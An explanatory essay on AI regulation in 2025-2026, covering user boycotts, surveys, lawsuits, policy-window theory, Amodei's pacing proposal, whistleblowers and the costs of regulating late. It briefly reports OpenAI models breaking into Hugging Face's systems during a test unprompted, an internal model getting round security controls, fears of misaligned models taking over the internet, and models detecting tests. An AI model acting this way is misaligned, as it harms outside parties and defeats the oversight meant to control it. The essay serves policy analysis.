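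The campaign kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 and said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A small group succeeded because its members cared intensely, while most users probably did not notice which model they had.

### Do people leave over safety?

The best-measured boycott began over a military contract. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) links the boycott to a $200 million Pentagon contract.

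On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app was 295% higher than the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Sensor Tower. Those who deleted it could still be a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% increase would bring the figure to about four in 1,000.

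| Sensor Tower's measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT deletions in the US, 28 February | Up 295% in a day |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, 28 February | Up 775% in a day |
| ChatGPT downloads in the US, 28 February | Down 13% in a day |
| ChatGPT daily users in the US, 28 February | Down 13% in a day |
| ChatGPT daily users in the US, compared with the previous week | Down 2% |
| ChatGPT daily users worldwide, 2 March | Up 3% in a day |
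| Claude revenue from in-app purchases, 28 February | Up 25% in a day |

The 13% fall in daily users probably includes a normal weekend dip, so the 2% fall is a better measure of the boycott's effect. Claude gained proportionally much more than ChatGPT lost. It became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store and overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

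The campaign's own figures are harder to interpret because they don't count lost customers. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports the campaign's claim that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a message or registering on a website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives a later claim of 2.5 million signatures. The research firm Similarweb cautioned that factors besides the dispute may have helped Claude, and Lee mentions one, a new feature that let people import what another chatbot had remembered about them.

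The boycott may have influenced the contract. On 2 March Altman announced new wording to bar deliberate surveillance of Americans and admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. Some of OpenAI's employees had also objected, so the pressure came from both customers and staff. The boycott did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth for long, since its weekly users grew by about a third by November.

Some people will switch AI providers for ethical reasons, at least when a rival has publicly refused what their own provider accepted. This is weaker evidence that they would switch over a missing safety test. Military surveillance is easy to understand, and the news covered the choice between the two companies for days, while a late model card is harder to understand and gets less coverage.

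Most ChatGPT users are on the free version, so OpenAI loses no subscription revenue when they leave. Large business customers have more financial influence, but little of what they do shows up in app data.

### Why heavy users want regulation

People who use AI often are nearly as likely to want more regulation as everyone else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 Americans in June and July. The survey defined "often" as many times or almost every day in the past month.

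| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| About the right amount | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Too much | 6% | 8% | 13% |

The eight-point gap in the top row could be due to chance, because the survey included only 253 non-users. Heavy users were, if anything, less likely than non-users to think the government had done too much. Navigator Research found a similar pattern in October, when 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation.

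Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still mean it when she tells pollsters she wants regulation, just as a driver who exceeds 100 kilometres an hour on an empty road may vote for a lower speed limit. Like Olson's scattered citizens, she has little reason to act alone: if she quit, she would lose a useful tool and make the model almost no safer. A law would bind every company without requiring her to give up anything by herself.

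Some people also have little choice. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, found that 31% of employed people said their job required them to use AI. Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Like YouGov, Rutgers surveyed online volunteers, but that matters less when comparing daily users with all respondents.

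Heavy users also judge AI differently depending on what it affects. In Annenberg's spring survey, 72% of them expected it to help medical research. In the summer, 69% expected it to harm privacy and 55% expected it to harm children's safety online. Someone with these opinions has good reasons to keep using AI and to want rules for it.

### Harms that users can't see

Every safeguard users won dealt with something people could observe, such as a conversation on a dead child's phone, an altered photograph or a published contract. Ordinary use reveals almost nothing about a model's dangerous capabilities.

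Customers may see a safeguard against their own potential misuse as a fault in the product. A biology student whose harmless questions set off a weapons filter might move to a chatbot that answers them. To the company, her departure looks like evidence that the filter is too strict. The people the filter protects can't provide evidence in its favor, because the attack didn't happen.

Lawsuits don't fill this gap, since a customer generally can't sue over a crime that a model might help someone else commit. They work better against harms that recur, as they may have in cases about teenagers' use of chatbots.

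### When officials take up the complaint

Government lawyers can go further than individual users. Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had already sued in June. The eight states coordinated their cases and share the same lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

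Families had already made many of these claims, including that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions. But the states added matters that no ordinary user could have discovered by talking to a chatbot. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research, accuse it of releasing models after too little testing, and warn that AI agents could act against their users' intentions. Iowa brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

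Under consumer protection law, a state can sue a company for misleading customers about its precautions without showing that a dangerous capability has injured anyone. Courts have yet to test these accusations.

The FTC is using similar powers nationally. In 2025 it inquired into how companion chatbots affected children, soon after families had brought that issue to court. In a broader investigation in 2026, it demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later in October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models.

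An agency that can demand internal documents can learn much of what users can't. But the FTC's powers over unfair or deceptive practices, like other existing law, don't include approving models before release. A developer could also protect itself against a charge of deception by promising less about safety, which would leave customers with even less information.

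## Do warnings and accidents speed up oversight?

Warnings and accidents drew quick promises from AI developers in 2023 and 2026, but no US law followed within three months in either case. Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments leave a problem alone for years and then act in a hurry, and two of their theories help identify what was missing each time.

### Focusing events and policy windows

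Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't quietly manage the news. Such an event mostly helps people who already wanted a change, and it changes little if nobody has organised to take advantage of it.

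The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a good example of an accident that sped up oversight. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for such spills, largely over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Seventeen months after the spill, the Oil Pollution Act became law and left the state rules in place. Similar disputes over preemption have held up AI legislation, so the example is mildly encouraging for people who want a federal AI law. But the spill covered a coastline in oil on television, and no AI accident has yet caused such visible damage.

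In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that attention alone isn't enough to change policy. He thought a policy window opens when three conditions coincide: officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the political mood and the people in office favour action. Advocates often prepare a proposal years ahead and wait for a problem that suits it. Windows tend to close quickly, sometimes because officials take a small step and feel they have dealt with the problem.

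With hindsight, anyone can use Kingdon's theory to blame a failure on whichever condition looks weakest. Comparing governments that heard the same warnings makes the theory a little easier to test.

### The warnings of 2023

In an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it.

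The statement made no specific request, which made it easy for a chief executive to sign. The letter did make one, but it had very little effect. Google announced in May that it was already training its Gemini model, and Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after signing the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and may not have planned to start that soon anyway.

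Neither document was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because nothing had happened. The signatories were making a forecast, and a legislator could reasonably wait to see whether it came true.

Officials did respond, however. The White House called in the heads of four companies in early May, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety in June, and seven companies made their voluntary commitments in July. In April, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited the pause letter in their own open letter. The Parliament adopted a position in June that included duties for general-purpose models. It had been working on such duties before the pause letter appeared, so the warnings probably strengthened an existing plan.

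### The accident and the resignation of 2026

Some of the proposals debated in autumn 2026 were older than the accident that drew attention to them. On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). In July Hassabis proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry. He modelled it on the private regulator that supervises American stockbrokers and expected the industry would have to pay for it, as Huamani reports.

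Later that month more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were careful not to ask for a slowdown yet, and the letter says only that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026).

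That summer, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had asked them to. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes many people becoming far more alarmed as details emerged, partly because of what they learned about how closely developers were supervising their models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident counts as a focusing event mainly because it suggested that greater harm was possible. This makes it a weaker focusing event than an oil spill, since people have to accept an argument about future models before it frightens them.

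On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024. A view may last only a second of scrolling, so the comparison is more informative than the total.

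As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

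In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who wanted politicians to make AI a priority nearly doubled between August and early October. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins over the summer, and most of the year's increase came after people inside the companies spoke out. Their warnings may have moved voters more than the accident did. The polls can't establish this, because the warnings relied on the accident as evidence and the White House accord was in the news during the same weeks.

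### Amodei's argument

Amodei's essay, published four days after Coxon resigned, marked a change of mind. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. That month he also complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the alarm of 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable.

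*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned but more capable models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own, so he wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

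He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that time for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong, so he believes even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

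This argument is good for research but weaker for government. Amodei also wants extra time so that the public can debate how to use AI, and legislators could have used six months in 2023 for that debate even if the models were too simple to study.

His plan has three steps, which he thinks need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
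2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is meant to make the other steps verifiable. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

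Pacing, in his sense, means that companies would take "adequate time" to make models safe and evaluators would confirm it. It does not mean halting training. The AI Futures Project uses the term more strictly, to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. Its version would be harder to agree on but easier for a regulator to enforce, since "adequate" can be interpreted loosely.

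On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into principles for a law. He asked for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of six weeks earlier would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure whether it was better than passing nothing.

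### Who agreed, and who slowed down

Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but objected to a handful of companies controlling the process. Zuckerberg and Huang refused, preferring to let each company set its own pace. Huang's company sells chips to most of the others, so it would lose business if they all trained fewer models.

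The response was cooler outside the industry. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's second essay met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security controls, and Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Only Anthropic's delay, which was a precaution, is much evidence that a company will slow down before something goes wrong, since OpenAI's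 followed a failure.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay sets a developer back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a big sacrifice if the pause were only for show. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

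The delay is much smaller than the recent acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year, at the doubled pace METR estimated, would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. METR's assessment ended in October, so it could not measure the effect of the later delay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's call to slow down, and the contrast fairly describes the company up to that point.

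Google shows no sign of having slowed either. It made four releases that autumn, after Hassabis had endorsed the essay, though a company can release frequent updates while slowing the training of its next large model. Still, no published measurement shows that any developer's models are now improving more slowly than they were in the summer.

### What each period produced

The periods in the table start with the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 and Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. The second period is a week short of three months.

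| Response | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments at the White House | Seven companies, after 52 days | Six companies, after 17 days |
| Access for outside evaluators | A general promise of external testing | Anthropic and OpenAI promise employee-like access |
| International | Britain announces a summit | The White House moves to set up an incident hotline with China |
| New US law on frontier models | None | None |

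The 2026 response was faster, and the promise of access was more specific. Some of the response would probably have happened anyway. The hotline, for instance, came out of a Chinese state visit, which takes a long time to arrange.

In 2023, what Washington most clearly lacked was a ready proposal. The pause letter listed some policies, such as audits and the tracking of large computing clusters, but nobody had turned them into a bill that Congress could vote on. Biden was willing to act, but his staff still took until October to produce an executive order, which needed no votes. The European Parliament already had a draft law when it heard the same warnings, and it added duties to that law within three months of the letter. This comparison supports Kingdon's theory, although the divided Congress might have blocked even a good bill in 2023.

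By September 2026 Congress had several detailed bills, and officials could study California's law in operation. The missing condition was political will, since Trump and Johnson opposed binding rules. In mid-September experts feared that the window for regulation would close before the midterm elections, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). The accord could easily have helped close it, because it let the president respond to the alarm without asking Congress for anything. Kingdon also observed that elections can open a window by changing who holds office. The Democratic victory in November did that in Congress, but the president kept his veto.

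Legislatures can pass AI laws without a disaster to prompt them. California did so in 2025, when it passed its frontier law after a veto, a year of work and an expert report. Its legislators had a proposal, a sponsor and eventually a governor willing to sign.

### Employees who speak out

Insiders often know things that regulators and users can't find out, and they usually suffer for speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about AI's dangers. A year later, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers to let staff raise concerns with the public and regulators.

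A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, because the person gives up a large salary, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself. The people who resign are likely to be the most worried, while colleagues who disagree have little reason to post about it. Coxon's posts were mainly about how the companies behaved and what their staff believed, which outside readers can't check. That made Hubinger's reply valuable, since it confirmed the description and came from someone who had decided to stay.

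Safety researchers who stay at a company can face risks too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

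Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers sent and which rule it broke. OpenAI is entitled to protect secrets, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for good reasons. But the dismissals may discourage others whichever account is right. Less than a month earlier, Altman had promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee, and that access is much less useful if employees are afraid to answer evaluators' questions.

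California law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues responsible for dealing with it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who reports to one may not be protected.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics think developers warn about AI for commercial gain. Trent (2026) makes the bluntest version of this argument in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, claiming that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and talks about slowing the frontier to keep competitors out. Saying that a product could threaten humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote.

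The marketing theory explains vague warnings about the future better than it explains the events of 2026. Learning that a supplier's models broke into another company's systems might impress business customers, but it is unlikely to reassure them. Coxon had left the industry and said his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Many of the more than 1,000 employees who signed the July letter presumably own shares, but they were asking for tools that could one day delay their own products.

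One commenter on the LessWrong post about Anthropic's delay offers a calculation that could explain why a developer who fears extinction keeps building the technology. Suppose the developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely, so the developer should continue while asking for rules that slow everybody. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can believe it is the most careful. If five companies all believe this, at least four are wrong, yet each has a sincere reason to keep building.

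Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better objection because it doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. He agrees that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to set. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the share sale. Karpf also challenges the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

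The same worry applies to the second step of Amodei's plan. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers would pay more for less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". An exemption could protect the current leaders, because they would decide together how fast others may catch up. If a government set the limits and enforced them on every developer, the companies would not have to agree on a pace among themselves and so would not need an exemption.

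## Is it reasonable to regulate late?

A government that limits developers early may choose the wrong limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends having waited for binding rules. He recalls that Anthropic could see in 2023 that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first, so that legislators could use the resulting evidence to write a more precise law later. The argument suited Anthropic, which a stricter law would have restricted, but Amodei has since asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for approving aircraft.

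### The case for waiting

Some early fears about AI look misplaced now. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic for a page, and a law based on OpenAI's initial fear would have restricted it.

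China issued its first rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. They required companies to label what the software produced. By the following August, China had a second set of rules for generative AI. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, calls the first rules a striking example of rapid obsolescence. Chinese agencies could correct this mistake fairly easily because they can add rules without a vote, which would have been much harder for the US Congress.

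Early rules can also favour large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those services became 17% more concentrated. Frontier AI is a partial exception because the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten American firms building the most advanced systems, so a rule can exempt all other firms. It might still discourage those firms from building such systems.

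Delaying a useful technology harms people too, but they are harder to count than accident victims. By Amodei's figures, a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and some patients die waiting for drugs that work. Bad rules can also be hard to remove. In 2009 the EU decided that websites must get visitors' consent before storing most cookies, the small files that can track them, and people still click through the resulting pop-ups. The European Commission proposed a replacement law in 2017 and gave up on it in 2025.

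Londono, the Cato Institute analyst, warns that inflexible rules could "smother a fast-moving technology" while people are still learning what it is good for. He expects that if a government tightens its rules for today's models, it will tighten them further for each more powerful one. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks", because such regulation would obstruct extraordinary benefits.

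*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, in reply to McGinnis. The declaration says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Governments can still argue about which measures are cost-effective. A yearly audit would probably qualify, but a moratorium might not.

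### The case against waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to choose differently later has value. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises their argument, which both supporters and critics of late regulation can use. A law that is hard to repeal limits later choices, and so does releasing a model that anyone can download. The release is harder to undo, because a legislature can eventually repeal a bad law but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers.

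Both sides can also cite the early internet. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) points to the mid-1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration worked together on a light-touch framework for online commerce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested, points to earlier security failures. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student wrote a program to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted him but left the weaknesses in place, and businesses then built on the insecure design. These accounts are compatible, since light rules may have helped online trade grow while leaving it vulnerable to theft. It is impossible to know whether an early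 security rule would have prevented the thefts or held back the trade.

Industries also get better at resisting rules as they grow, and they often hold the best evidence about their products. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies publicly emphasised uncertainty about the harms of smoking after their own research had confirmed them. The first American rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packs, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. The companies settled with the states in 1998 and paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but these developers also know more about their products than anyone who might regulate them.

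For some dangers, there may be no conclusive evidence until the damage is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon will do without watching one explode. However, that prediction relies on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory for new AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued for acting early because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep deployed models from causing harm, and models can spread quickly.

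### An example with numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs 10 today and would prevent all the harm from a new technology. The technology has a 10% chance of causing harm of 200, so the average harm if it is never regulated is 20, and the rule is worth having. Within a year, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmless, the government needs no rule. If it is harmful, the government can write a better rule that costs only 4, but a share of the harm, *f*, will already be irreversible.

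Waiting therefore costs, on average, 10% of (200*f* + 4), or 20*f* + 0.4, which is less than 10 when *f* is below 0.48. Even if 40% of the harm is irreversible, waiting costs 8.4 and is the better choice, because there is a 90% chance that the government avoids paying for a rule it didn't need.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Average cost of an early rule | Average cost of waiting | Waiting is better if |
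|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20*f* + 0.4 | *f* is below 0.48 |
| The chance of harm is 5% | 10 | 10*f* + 0.2 | *f* is below 0.98 |
| The chance of harm is 20% | 10 | 40*f* + 0.8 | *f* is below 0.23 |
| The early rule prevents only half the harm and nobody corrects it | 20 | 20*f* + 0.4 | *f* is below 0.98 |
| The government can cancel the early rule after a year and save half its cost | 5.5 | 20*f* + 0.4 | *f* is below 0.255 |
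| The government has only a 50% chance of acting once it knows | 10 | 10*f* + 10.2 | Never |

### What the disagreement turns on

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about *f*, which varies with the type of harm. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering within days, so most of the potential harm was avoidable. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, or escapes its developer's control, *f* could be close to 1.

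They also disagree about how much a year's wait would reveal. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden, irreversible change favour acting early. With AI, it also matters how people learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as a developer expands the technology. The example assumes learning by waiting. If people learn about a model mainly by deploying it, the public bears the risk while legislators wait for the result.

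The last row of the table may matter most in the United States. According to research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company that puts off an investment has an option only if it has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a real decision to make. Congress has the right to act later, but four years of failed bills give little reason to expect that it will. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the government has at least a 51% chance of acting on what it learns, even if all the harm is reversible.

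Regulating late is therefore reasonable when harms start small, people can see them, and the government is gathering evidence and can act on it. Many problems with chatbots probably meet those conditions, though waiting still leaves the first families affected unprotected. The case for waiting is much weaker for weapons and loss of control, where the first disaster could do most of the damage.

### Should developers wait too?

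Some advocates of early action want developers to wait while researchers make the technology safer. One option from the AI Futures Project would cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Under that cap, a single company could still create a risk of about 11% a year, which is more than any aviation regulator would accept.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both a cap close to this one and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without further safety research. If developers used all their computing power for that research, they could halve the danger every 2.9 months and meet the cap after about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with a one-year delay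 they would have 30 months in total. The government could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the result is not a forecast. But it shows that "slow down until it is safe" could mean a few months or many years.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare now by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and building the capacity to test models, rather than impose early restrictions or leave the matter to the market. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and companies could carry on largely as before. These preparations are a cheap way to improve the odds in the table's last row, but they prevent nothing unless a later government uses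 them.

Even people who worry about advanced AI find it hard to choose rules in advance. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh concedes that some proposals look great at first but fail when he works through their effects in particular scenarios.

### Rules triggered by capabilities

A government can write a rule now that takes effect only when a model becomes dangerous enough, much as companies do in their own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models that show high-impact capabilities in evaluations or use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that changes in how developers build models have undermined both triggers. For instance, a developer can now improve results by letting a model work longer on each answer, which doesn't add to the count of training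 operations.

Bommasani and colleagues explain why no trigger for regulation is perfect. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, which gives it time to prepare, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists, which is too late to govern its training. The number of people a model affects becomes clear only after release.

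Triggers work best when the test measures the harmful thing itself. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. A bank's size is a rougher measure of the danger it poses. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face tougher federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was below the new threshold, but its collapse in March 2023 still caused a wider panic. AI tests are more like bank size than lead limits, especially if models can detect when they are being tested.

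### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again. The House draft of June 2026 used one to limit its preemption of state laws to three years.

Expiry dates do not guarantee a careful review. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two kept expiry dates but did not lapse until March 2020.

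Useful rules can lapse by accident too. In September 2025, a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute, although it had support in both parties. Congress revived it about six weeks later. If an AI safety law had an expiry date, its opponents could end it just by blocking the renewal.

Regular reviews avoid that danger because the rule stays in force in the meantime, but regulators can finish them late. The US Environmental Protection Agency must review each pesticide every 15 years. It could not finish the first round by the October 2022 deadline, and Congress gave it four more years.

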